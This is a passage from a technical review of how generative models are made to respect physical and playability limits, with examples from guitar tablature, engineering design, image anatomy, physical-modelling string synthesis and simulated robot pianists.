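| Correction during generation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 2.97 |
| Training on full runs | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Simulator | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

The model that corrected its outputs during generation met both written constraints perfectly, but the balls jittered to avoid each other and their energy changed about 100 times as much as in the simulator. The constraints did not include conservation of energy, so the corrections could violate it. Training on full runs nearly eliminated violations of the written constraints and caused little of this jitter or energy change.

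The method also worked on predicted paths of cars in traffic, where the off-road rate fell from 9.03 to 0.30 percent and collisions fell from 0.42 percent to zero. The predictions became less varied, with the spread of final positions falling from 2.75 to 1.91. Some of that loss is desirable because it comes from cars no longer leaving the road. The method needs a differentiable measure of violation and enough memory to trace every step. It still computes a correction from the predicted clean sample at each step, so the Jensen gap remains inside the process. However, the loss on the finished output can train the model to compensate.

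### Playability as a loss

Musical rules can also become training penalties. The model in *Playability-Aware Audio-to-Tablature Guitar Transcription via Diffusion Models* turns a guitar recording into strings and frets. Its training adds five terms to the usual loss:

- **Hand span:** how far the fretted notes exceed the largest feasible stretch, by the formula given earlier.
- **Fret position:** the average distance in frets between the predicted and correct positions.
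- **Strings:** how little the predicted and correct sets of strings overlap.
- **Note names:** how little the predicted and correct sets of note names overlap.
- **Harmony:** how far apart the two chords are on the circle of fifths, an ordering of the notes in which neighbours are harmonically close.

Only the hand-span term expresses a physical limit. The other four compare the output with the correct tablature, which is available because the task is to transcribe an existing performance. A model that composes new music has no correct tablature, so only the hand-span term would carry over directly. All five terms use the model's probabilities for each fret instead of its single best guess, because a jump from one fret to the next has no gradient.

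On a 5.9-hour collection of recordings, the five terms together raised the accuracy score for strings and frets from 0.740 to 0.795. The hand-span term alone raised it to 0.773. On another collection, GuitarSet, the score rose only from 0.841 to 0.845. The hand-span term was left out there because some players used a capo. A string held down by a capo can look like a fretted note in the data even though no finger is on it, so the term could have penalised playable chords.

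The paper gives no figures for unplayable chords, so it does not show whether the hand-span term reduced them. With that term alone, the share of played notes that the model missed rose from 14.5 to 17.7 percent, possibly because leaving out a note also shortens the stretch.

### Training on infeasible examples

Examples that break the limit contain information that feasible outputs alone don't. Engineers often already have such examples, because building a data set of valid designs usually means discarding many invalid ones.

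*Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) adds infeasible examples to the training of a GAN. The discriminator, the network that evaluates the generator's outputs, learns to recognise three classes instead of two: feasible data, infeasible data and generated outputs. The generator is trained to produce outputs that the discriminator classes as feasible data. An extra loss term rewards variety, because a generator that only avoids violations tends to produce the same few safe outputs.

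The first test used points in a plane, where the feasible points form clusters and each cluster has a forbidden hole in its middle. The extra term for variety was turned off to isolate the effect of the data. The table shows the percentage of generated points that broke the rule.

| Infeasible examples | 1,000 feasible examples | 4,000 feasible | 16,000 feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 11.6 | 11.9 |
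| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 4,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 16,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

A model trained on 1,000 feasible and 1,000 infeasible examples produced about one sixth as many violations as a model trained on 16,000 feasible examples. Without infeasible examples, using sixteen times as much feasible data didn't reduce the violations.

The gains were smaller on twelve real engineering tasks. The new method significantly reduced the share of invalid designs in eight of them compared with an ordinary network, for example from 1.74 to 0.53 percent for welded beams and from 4.78 to 3.84 percent for car bodies in crash tests. For ship hulls, the share fell only from 94.0 to 92.1 percent. An older method, which puts infeasible examples and generated outputs into one class, produced fewer invalid designs than the new one in eight of the twelve tasks, but its designs were less varied and often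 matched the data less well.

If nobody has collected infeasible examples, the generator can provide them. Osaka, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Self-Augmented Diffusion Guidance for Physics-Informed Generation*, train an ordinary diffusion model, generate samples from it, and measure the residual of each one. They then train a new model that takes the residual as an extra input, on the generated samples and the real data together. To generate, they set this input to zero and exaggerate its effect:

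$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon(x_t, t, 0) - w\,\epsilon(x_t, t),$$

where $\epsilon(x_t, t)$ is the noise estimate without the extra input and $w$ is the strength of the exaggeration.

This method needs no gradient and measures each sample only once, which matters when measuring a sample means running a long fluid simulation. The reported deviations from the physical laws on fluid problems were much smaller, and they fell further when the method was combined with a residual loss or with corrections during generation. But setting the input to zero doesn't guarantee that the output will have zero residual. Also, every real example has a residual of zero, so the model can't fully separate "obeys the law" from "looks like the real data".

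### Preference pairs for anatomy

No formula measures how wrong a badly drawn hand is, but people can recognize the error. Li and colleagues reduced anatomical errors through extra training on pairs of pictures that differ mainly in one fault. To make each pair, they generated a picture of a person, had people check it, and then damaged one part. They did this either by telling an image editor to repaint a region with an anatomical error, or by altering the skeleton that guides the image generator and generating the picture again. Eleven annotators checked about 25,000 pairs and kept 10,652.

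The training method builds on direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour one output over another. For a good picture $x_g$ and a faulty one $x_f$, it measures a gap

$$\delta = [L(x_f) - L_{\text{ref}}(x_f)] - [L(x_g) - L_{\text{ref}}(x_g)],$$

where $L$ is the model's ordinary training loss on a picture and $L_{\text{ref}}$ is the loss before this extra training. The gap grows when the model gets relatively better at the good picture than at the faulty one.

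The standard version minimises $-\ln\sigma(\beta\delta)$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. This loss keeps falling as the gap $\delta$ grows, so training keeps widening the gap. Li and colleagues instead minimise $(\delta - \tau)^2$, which is lowest when the gap equals a fixed value $\tau$. They also give the pixels in the damaged region 11 times the weight of the rest. The table shows the results for FLUX.1-dev. The quality score comes from a model trained to predict human ratings.

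| Extra training | Pictures with anatomical errors (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 10.31 |
| Good pictures only | 39.1 | 10.32 |
| Damaged pairs, standard loss | 29.3 | 9.68 |
| Damaged pairs, fixed gap and extra weight | 28.9 | 10.36 |

Training on the good pictures alone hardly helped, which supports the idea that a model learns a limit better when it also sees violations. But the pairs have to isolate the fault. When Li and colleagues trained on ranked pairs of separately generated pictures, the error rate was 41.5 percent, almost the same as with no extra training. Even the best version leaves errors in more than a quarter of the pictures.

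### Masking impossible choices

A program can stop a next-token model from breaking a limit by ruling out the tokens that would break it before one is selected. *Explicit Note-Event Tokenization and Pitch-Validity Constrained Decoding for MIDI-to-Tablature Transcription* does this for guitar positions. For each note, the program lists the strings and frets that produce its pitch, as the earlier playability test does, and gives every other position a probability of zero. Six strings with 25 positions each make 150 choices, of which only four produce MIDI note 57.

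In a test on 519 songs, masking eliminated wrong pitches, which had affected 7.4 percent of notes. It also raised the share of notes with the same string and fret as the published tablature from 77.1 to 85.1 percent. Correcting wrong positions after generation raised it only to 77.4 percent. This comparison overstates the advantage of masking, because the masked version copied each note's timing from the input, while the correction program worked from output that contained the model's timing errors. The other 15 percent of notes in the masked version had the right pitch in a different position, which a guitarist may well be able to play.

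A chord can be unplayable even when every note has the correct pitch. *TART* therefore combines its limit on fret span with a second mask that stops a chord from using the same string twice. The evaluation doesn't measure how much these masks contribute on their own.

A mask that checks only the current note can leave a later note with no legal position. Suppose a chord contains notes 45 and 40, and the model writes 45 first, at fret 5 of the lowest string. Note 40 can be played only on that string, so the model should have put 45 on the open fifth string. *TART* reduces this risk with beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial sequences at each step instead of one. A mask that also checks the notes still to come would eliminate the risk, but it takes more computing.

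Masking also changes how often the model produces each kind of output. Suppose a model opens half of its phrases with a high chord and half with a low one. Only 10 percent of its continuations are playable after the high chord, but all are playable after the low chord. Without masking, about 9 percent of the model's playable phrases open with the high chord. With masking, half of its phrases still do, and they have to continue in ways to which the model assigns low probability.

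### Guidance and projection

A diffusion model changes all parts of an output together, so a program can't simply remove a choice. It can instead push the sample towards feasibility after each step. Osaka and colleagues describe an earlier method, CoCoGen, that does this with the residual's gradient:

$$x_{i-1} = \text{Solver}(x_i) - \gamma\,\nabla\lVert r(x_i)\rVert^2.$$

The solver takes the ordinary denoising step, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push.

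The rule $x^2 = 1$ shows why $\gamma$ is hard to choose. The gradient of $(x^2-1)^2$ is $4x(x^2-1)$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, and ignoring the solver, a sample at 0.8 moves to 0.92, closer to the valid value 1. But a sample at 2 moves to −0.4, past 1 and towards −1. A smaller $\gamma$ avoids this but may leave violations. Liang and colleagues add that a sampler with few steps needs stronger pushes, which can move the sample into regions where the network's estimates are unreliable.

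Bastek and colleagues tested CoCoGen on load-bearing parts. It lowered the residual by 19 percent, but the error in the amount of material rose from 2.9 to 4.0 percent. It helped moderately on Darcy flow, and some samples failed to converge.

Projection replaces the push with an exact move. The program finds the nearest output in the feasible set $F$:

$$P(x) = \arg\min_{y \in F}\,\lVert y - x\rVert.$$

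Christopher, Baek and Fioretto introduced this approach, projected diffusion, in 2024. Liang and colleagues describe it as projecting the noisy sample at every denoising step. That can distort the process, because a noisy sample isn't supposed to satisfy the rule. In the example with +1 and −1, adding noise of standard deviation 1 spreads the values from about −3 to 3. Projection moves all of them to exactly +1 or −1, unlike anything the network was trained on at that noise level.

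Osaka and colleagues describe several newer methods that avoid projecting noisy samples. They use flow-matching models, which follow a smooth path from noise to data:

1. From the current noisy sample, estimate where the path will end.
2. Project or otherwise correct this estimate so that it satisfies the constraint.
3. Move back to the next noise level along a path that leads to the corrected estimate, and repeat.

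The estimate in step 1 is again an average, so the Jensen gap can still affect the early steps. If the last operation is an exact projection, the finished output satisfies the constraint, but only the projected constraints are guaranteed. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one such method enforced the conditions at the edge of the map but not the flow equation inside it, and its residual on Darcy flow was practically the same as the unconstrained model's.

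Projection also requires finding the nearest feasible output. This is easy for a pitch range, but Bastek and colleagues point out that no formula for it is generally known for equations such as those of fluid flow.

### Outputs that pile up at the boundary

When a program corrects an invalid output by moving it to the nearest feasible point, the output lands on the edge of the feasible set. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* found nearly all the outputs of one such generator within about a millionth of the edge, as noted in the earlier discussion of coverage. These outputs can satisfy the constraint and still be unrealistic. In a taxi record, for example, the drop-off can't come before the pick-up. If a program corrects every invalid record by moving the drop-off to the pick-up time, the corrected records pass the test but describe trips that took no time.

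In the experiments, the correction ran during training as well as afterwards. Because it made every output valid, training did little to teach the generator realistic trip lengths, and almost every trip ended up at the edge of the allowed range.

Common quality checks don't detect this because they examine each column separately. Pick-up times and drop-off times each look realistic, because a few minutes are negligible on a scale of days or weeks, but the difference between them is wrong. A useful check compares the *margin*, the amount by which each output satisfies the constraint, with the margin in the real data. The paper uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For the corrected generator, the distance was between 0.57 and 1.00 on four data sets. On two of them, the same generator matched the individual columns better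 than its rival did.

A simple ratio, available before training, predicts the problem:

$$R = \frac{\text{spread of the quantities}}{\text{spread of the margin}}.$$

If pick-up times and trip durations have standard deviations of one week and ten minutes, $R$ is about 1,000. When $R$ is high, a generator can reproduce the pick-up and drop-off times almost perfectly and still put the drop-off before the pick-up in about half of the records. A training penalty helps little because it has a useful gradient for only about one output in $R$. On a set of molecular energies with very high values of $R$, a penalty raised the share of satisfied constraints only from 49 to 58 percent.

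The alternative is to change what the model generates. Instead of two times, it generates the pick-up time $a$ and an unrestricted number $z$, and a formula computes the drop-off:

$$b = a + \ln(1 + e^z).$$

The logarithm is always positive, so every trip takes some time, and the model learns trip length separately. The distance between real and generated margins fell to between 0.04 and 0.10.

An exact equation is certain to hold only if it is built into how the output is computed. A generator that produces electrocardiogram leads I, II and III as separate continuous numbers has zero probability of making II exactly equal to I + III, however strongly training penalizes violations. If it generates only I and III and a program adds them to get II, the equation always holds.

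The simple correction of moving outputs to the edge is good enough in other cases. An earlier study of the correction used six data sets, and the ratio was between 1 and 4 for five of them. On these data sets, the correction matched the real margins about as well as a combined method did, and using the formula everywhere was worse. On one data set of loans, the distance was 0.13 with the correction and 0.66 with the formula. A smooth formula can't reproduce a margin that has exactly the same value, such as zero, in many records. The combined method uses the formula only where an unconstrained generator breaks the limit in more than 10 percent of its outputs and no single margin value accounts for more than 20 percent of the data.

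All of these experiments used tables of numbers with linear constraints, so they don't show how common the effect is in pictures or music. It could arise there too. If 5 percent of the notes in a guitar part are too low and a program raises each of them to E2, at least 5 percent of the notes will be E2.

### Building constraints in or repairing outputs

Bastek and colleagues argue that corrections during or after generation are "fundamentally limited" because they leave the model's learned distribution unchanged. The jittering balls and the zero-length taxi trips support this view, since in both cases the correction satisfied the written rule but spoiled something that nobody had written down. Correcting a wrong note after generation causes a further problem in music, because a next-token model chooses each note to fit the earlier ones, so the later notes in the phrase were chosen to fit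 the wrong note.

Training rarely removes violations completely. Training on full runs came close, but most of the other methods left many violations. For example, a quarter of the pictures still had errors in the hands, and nearly all of the ship hulls were invalid. Someone who needs every output to be valid still has to check or correct them. Bastek and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can satisfy a constraint exactly if it is simple enough.

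Corrections are also easier to change than constraints learned in training. A mask for piano chords can take each pianist's reach as an input, while a model trained with one reach in its loss has to be retrained for a pianist with a different reach, unless it was trained with reach as an input. If a rule turns out to be wrong, a developer can delete it from a mask more easily than from the model's weights.

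Rejection avoids the boundary problem. The program discards each infeasible output and generates another, so the outputs it keeps follow the model's own distribution restricted to feasible outputs. If a share $e$ of outputs is infeasible, one valid output takes $1/(1-e)$ attempts on average. That is 1.01 attempts at a violation rate of 1 percent, but about 17 at the 94 percent rate for ship hulls. Training that lowers the violation rate reduces the number of attempts, so it works well with rejection.

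The best choice depends mostly on the form of the limit. A formula suits equations and orderings, and a mask suits a rule that a program can check note by note. Generators that drive a simulator build the limits in through the simulator. When no program can test a limit reliably, as with the limits of a hand in a photograph, neither correction nor rejection guarantees that the output obeys it. Suppose a judge catches 64 percent of faulty pictures and wrongly rejects 18 percent of good ones, roughly as the specially trained judge described earlier did. Discarding the pictures it rejects would lower the share with anatomical errors from 42 to about 24 percent for FLUX.1-dev, and from 29 to about 15 percent after Li and colleagues' training.

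## Generating the actions and simulating the result

In the methods described so far, a network generates the output, and developers steer, mask or correct it. A network can instead generate the actions of a player or body, such as which string a guitarist plucks and when, and a physical model can compute the result. The result then obeys every law in the model. If the network generates a bad pluck, the note will be bad, but the modelled string could still make it.

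*Physical modelling synthesis* applies this idea to sound. The program computes how an instrument vibrates instead of copying recordings of it.

### A string as two travelling waves

Let $y(x,t)$ be the sideways displacement of a string at position $x$ and time $t$. If the string has tension $T$ and mass $\mu$ per metre, an ideal string obeys

$$\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial t^2} = c^2\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x^2}, \qquad c = \sqrt{T/\mu}.$$

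The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of string, and the right side is proportional to how sharply the string curves there. Tension pulls a bend back towards a straight line. Jean d'Alembert solved the equation in 1747:

$$y(x,t) = f(x - ct) + g(x + ct).$$

The shape $f$ moves right at speed $c$ without changing, and the shape $g$ moves left. Any two shapes work, because either one's second derivative in time is $c^2$ times its second derivative in position.

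The ends of a string can't move, so the two waves must always cancel there. Each wave therefore reflects from an end upside down, and a second reflection turns it the right way up again. The motion repeats once the waves have travelled twice the string's length $L$, which happens $c/(2L)$ times a second, where $c$ is the wave speed. On a 650 mm string tuned to A2 (110 Hz), the waves travel at 143 metres per second.

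A *digital waveguide* stores the two waves as two lists of numbers. At every time step, each number moves one place along its list, and a number that reaches the end changes sign and joins the other list. Adding the two numbers stored for a point gives the string's motion there. According to the review *Four Decades of Digital Waveguides* (Tablas de Paula, Smith and colleagues, 2026), this method is exact for an ideal string at frequencies up to half the sampling rate, and it takes far less computing than solving the equation at every point.

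Real strings lose energy, so the program also needs a filter that weakens the waves, especially at high frequencies. The order of these operations doesn't affect the result, so the program can join the two lists into one loop and do all the filtering in one place.

### The Karplus-Strong algorithm

Kevin Karplus and Alex Strong published such a loop in 1983, but they didn't derive it from the physics of strings. They thought of it as a table of numbers that changes each time the program reads it. David Jaffe and Julius Smith then reinterpreted it as a string. At 44,100 samples a second, the algorithm makes a note near A2 as follows:

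1. Fill a list with 400 random numbers, which act as the pluck.
2. Send the first number in the list to the loudspeaker.
3. Average it with the number sent just before it.
4. Delete the first number from the list and add the average to the end.
5. Return to step 2.

A number takes 400 steps to move through the list. Averaging adds half a step, because the result represents a point midway between two samples. The sound therefore repeats every 400.5 samples, so its pitch is 44,100/400.5, or about 110.1 Hz.

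Averaging also makes the note fade. It barely changes a slow wave but flattens a fast one. The string's basic frequency (the fundamental) and its overtones are called *partials*. Each trip around the loop multiplies a partial of frequency $f$ by $\cos(\pi f/44{,}100)$, so the fiftieth partial, at about 5,500 Hz, falls to a thousandth of its starting strength in 0.8 seconds. The random numbers quickly turn into a clear tone that starts bright and becomes mellow, as a plucked string does.

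By the same formula, the fundamental would take 34 minutes to fade that far. No guitar string rings that long, so the simple loop satisfies its equation but not the physics of a real string. Multiplying the numbers by 0.99 on each trip reduces the time to about six seconds.

The loop can also be out of tune, because the list must contain a whole number of samples. The note C6, at 1,046.5 Hz, needs a list of 41.6 samples. With 42, the note is 15 cents (hundredths of a semitone) flat. Jaffe and Smith solved this with a filter that estimates values between samples.

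Other filters add more of the physics. Plucking a string a quarter of the way along leaves out every fourth partial, because those partials don't move at that point. A short extra delay, placed before the loop, reproduces this. The guitar's body also colours the sound. A program can store the body's response to a pluck and feed that into the loop in place of the random numbers, which avoids simulating the body.

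### Stiffness and stretched overtones

The ideal string bends freely, but a metal string resists bending, and this adds a force that matters most for the short waves of the high partials. Zheleznov, Bilbao and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Differentiable Modal Synthesis for Learning Nonlinear Dynamics*, include this force in their string equation. Their formula for the frequencies of the partials can be rewritten as

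$$f_n = n f_0\sqrt{1 + Bn^2}, \qquad B = \frac{\pi^3 E r^4}{4TL^2},$$

where $r$ is the string's radius and $E$ measures how strongly its material resists stretching. With $B = 0.0004$, the tenth partial is 34 cents above ten times $f_0$, and the twentieth is 128 cents above its multiple, which is more than a semitone. Doubling the radius at the same tension and length makes $B$ 16 times as large.

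In a loop, a filter that delays high frequencies less than low ones produces this stretching. For the A2 string with $B = 0.0004$, the tenth partial has to complete each trip around the loop about eight samples sooner than the fundamental. The single number $B$ determines the position of every partial, whereas a model that generates sound samples directly would have to learn that pattern from recordings.

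Similar models exist for other instruments. The row of tubes that Blue and colleagues used to infer a speaker's vocal tract from a recording can also be used to compute the sound from the shape of the tract. John Kelly and Carol Lochbaum built a speech synthesiser of this kind at Bell Labs in the early 1960s. A clarinet can be modelled as a tube with a reed that lets in more or less air as the pressure changes. In 1994 Yamaha released the VL1, a keyboard instrument based on such models.

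### Neural networks inside string models

The equations above assume small movements. A hard pluck stretches the string and raises its tension, so the pitch starts high and glides down as the vibration dies away. The stretching also passes energy between partials. Zheleznov and colleagues compute the ordinary vibration with the known formula and use a neural network only for the extra force from the stretching. Their solver is guaranteed to stay stable.

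The network was trained on 60 simulated plucks of low strings and tested on 60 plucks of strings up to half an octave higher, at a different sampling rate. The squared error was about 0.0003 of the signal's energy in the first 100 milliseconds. Over three seconds it was 0.07, or a typical error of 27 percent of the signal's amplitude. The result still sounded almost identical to the full simulation in informal listening, but there was no formal listening test. *Learning Nonlinear Dynamics in Physical Modelling Synthesis using Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) describes an earlier version that needed less computing than the full physical model.

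In *Identifying the nonlinear string dynamics with port-Hamiltonian neural networks*, Linares, Doras and Hélie (2026) build the rules for energy into a neural network, so the string it models can lose energy to friction but can't create it. On 60 simulated plucks, the network's relative squared error was about 0.0001. A network with no built-in physics had an error of about 1, roughly what it would get by predicting that the string never moves.

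Both studies used simulated strings. In *Sound Matching with a Differentiable Karplus-Strong Algorithm*, Tablas de Paula, Marttila and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce recordings of real acoustic guitars. Their network takes a recording and outputs the settings of an extended Karplus-Strong loop, such as the damping and the position of the pluck. They compared it with a synthesiser that adds sine waves and filtered noise without modelling a string. The best version of this synthesiser matched the recordings better on five of six measures. The string model scored better only on the sixth, a comparison of high-level features, and again there was no formal listening test.

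The string model did worse partly because its single loop leaves out the guitar's resonant body, the fingers touching the string and the string hitting the frets. A synthesiser without physical limits can imitate all of these, but it can also make sounds that no string could. Bowed strings are harder still to model. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Nonlinear Friction Model of Bow-string Interaction* (2025) reports that a network trained to obey the equations of bow friction had trouble at high bow forces, and the researchers haven't yet used it to make sound.

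A program can also generate the player's actions and use an ordinary neural network to produce the sound. *GuitarFlow* (2025) turns tablature, which gives the string and fret of every note, into the sound of an electric guitar. Listeners rated its sound only slightly more realistic than playback from Guitar Pro, a tablature program, but the difference was larger when both had amplifier distortion added. Since no physical model computes the sound, playable tablature doesn't guarantee a sound that a guitar could make.

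### Simulated pianists

An instrument model accepts any notes, so enforcing the player's limits requires a model of the player. *RoboPianist*, a test environment from 2023, simulates a keyboard with 88 keys on springs and two Shadow Hands, robot hands with 24 joints each. A program receives the notes of a score and moves the joints. It learns by trial and error, with a reward for pressing the right keys and no others.

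The simulated hands never play a chord they can't reach. If the score contains one, they miss some of its notes, so their errors are wrong or missing notes rather than impossible movements.

The original system needed people to mark which finger should play each note. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Dexterous Robotic Piano Playing at Scale*, removed this step. At each moment, their program assigns fingers to keys so that the fingers travel the shortest total distance:

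$$\min_{w}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,d_{ij},$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance from finger $j$ to key $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the program assigns that finger to that key and 0 otherwise. Every key gets one finger and no finger gets two keys. This is stricter than the limit for people, who can press two neighbouring keys with one thumb. The resulting fingerings also differ from human ones. In one chord, a pianist would use the index and ring fingers, but the robot hand can't spread those two far enough, so the program used the thumb and little finger.

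Chen and colleagues trained more than 2,000 programs, each on its own piece or section of a piece. They measured success by F1, which here combines the share of pressed keys that were correct with the share of required keys that the hands pressed. A perfect performance scores 1. About 79 percent of the programs scored above 0.75, which the researchers consider enough to play a piece reasonably well. They then trained a single network to imitate these programs on 900 pieces. Its F1 averaged about 0.80 on a test set of pieces it had trained on and 0.55 on 100 new ones.

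If simulated hands play a passage correctly, then hands of that kind can play it, but if they fail, the passage may be impossible or the program may not have learned it. The network scored only 0.55 on the 100 new pieces, even though people had presumably played them, since they came from transcribed piano recordings.

The reward in these systems depends on the keys but little on posture, so the hands often contort. *Enforcing Human-like Kinematics in Dexterous Piano Playing via Adversarial Posture Regularization* (Qiu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows simulated hands that hit the right notes with the idle fingers bent far back. The simulator allows this because it models the joints of a robot hand, not a human one.

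To correct this, they recorded 19 seconds of casual piano playing with a consumer virtual-reality headset. They trained a second network to distinguish the recorded movements from the simulated ones and rewarded the program for movements that this network classified as human. The table compares the results with those of PianoMime, an earlier system that follows fingertip positions from videos. The strain score is 0 when every joint is in the middle of its range and 1 when every joint is at its limit.

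| Piece | F1, PianoMime | F1, new method | Strain, PianoMime | Strain, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adieu | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.316 | 0.231 |
| Petrunko | 0.909 | 0.894 | 0.346 | 0.267 |
| Pirates | 0.969 | 0.954 | 0.363 | 0.230 |
| Stan | 0.982 | 0.968 | 0.351 | 0.291 |

Strain fell by 17 to 37 percent and accuracy by at most 1.7 percent. The middle and end joints of a human finger tend to bend together, and the simulated hands also came closer to this pattern in all four pieces. But the reward only encourages human-like postures, and Qiu and colleagues report that the need to hit the notes on time can still override it in very fast passages.

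### From motion to physics

Another way to get natural movements is to generate them with a model trained on recordings and then have a simulated body perform them. For *FürElise* (2024), Ruocheng Wang and colleagues recorded about ten hours of hand motion from 15 expert pianists. They trained a diffusion model on these recordings to generate hand movements for new scores. The movements weren't accurate enough to play the right notes, so the team trained simulated hands to follow them while pressing the correct keys.

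*PhysDiff* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2022) did something similar for whole bodies. Generated people often slide their feet along the ground, sink into it or float above it. At some denoising steps, a simulated body with weight and ground contact imitates the predicted clean motion, and its actual movement replaces the prediction. This is a form of projection that uses a simulator instead of a formula for the nearest feasible output. The combined error for sliding, sinking and floating fell by more than 78 percent on every data set.

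The simulated body can follow a movement only if the simulation contains whatever the movement depends on. For example, if a person in the training data climbs stairs but the simulation has only a flat floor, the body has no stairs to climb.

### Recovering the actions from recordings

A model that generates actions needs examples of actions to learn from, but most recordings contain only their result. Tablas de Paula and colleagues tested how well a network could recover the times of a guitarist's plucks by comparing its output with the recording. A useful comparison would show whether to move each pluck earlier or later. For sequences of five plucks, the standard comparisons of frequency content gave the correct direction for all five in at most 4.1 percent of tests.

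Training on artificial sounds avoids this because the settings that produced them are known. On such sounds, the network detected plucks with an F1 of 0.92 and had an average pitch error of 15 cents. On real guitar recordings, it often missed plucks and its pitch estimates were erratic. Separate programs that detect pitch and pluck times worked better on the real recordings, but their pitch errors averaged 294 cents on the artificial sounds, largely because they sometimes reported the wrong octave.

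Even a simulation that matches the data perfectly may not identify the cause. The network by Linares and colleagues recovered a string's tension, damping and mass per metre, but not its density, radius or elasticity. These three quantities enter the model only through the mass per metre and the stiffness, apart from a stretching term that the network learns separately. Doubling the radius, dividing the density by 4 and dividing the elasticity by 16 leaves both unchanged. Many different strings therefore give the same motion, so a model can reproduce the sound without showing whether the string could exist.

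Motion capture records the actions directly but requires equipment and willing players. Qiu and colleagues needed only 19 seconds of it because they used the recording as an example of natural posture, not as a performance to copy.

### What the simulation gets wrong or leaves out

Errors in the physical model cause errors in the output. Bae calculates that sending commands early to a self-playing piano reduces the average timing error from about 18 milliseconds to less than 1, but only if the assumed delays are right. In earlier measurements on a real self-playing piano, notes were between 20 milliseconds early and 30 milliseconds late.

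Simulated hands differ enough from real ones to cause trouble on real pianos. *HandelBot* (2026) reports that running simulated movements directly on robot hands risks damage and makes control unstable, so the system adjusts the movements by practising on the real piano. In *Learning to Play Piano in the Real World*, Zeulner, Crämer and colleagues (2025) used recordings of a real robot's playing to correct the simulator, then trained again. Their robot averaged an F1 of 0.881 on simple pieces such as "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star".

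Soft materials are especially hard to simulate. In their survey of video generators for robotics, *Robotic Video World Models*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) note that physics simulators simplify physical laws to save computation and do badly with objects that change shape, such as cloth. Video generators can imitate these objects without such simplifications, but they also produce objects that appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways.

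A correct model of the instrument also doesn't enforce the player's physical limits. If a program gives each of a guitar's six strings its own Karplus-Strong loop, a new note on a string replaces the old one, so the rule of one note per string holds automatically. But the program will still play fret 1 of the lowest string together with fret 20 of the highest, which one hand can't reach. To prevent this, the program needs either a simulated hand or a written rule about reach, such as the fret window used to check tablature.
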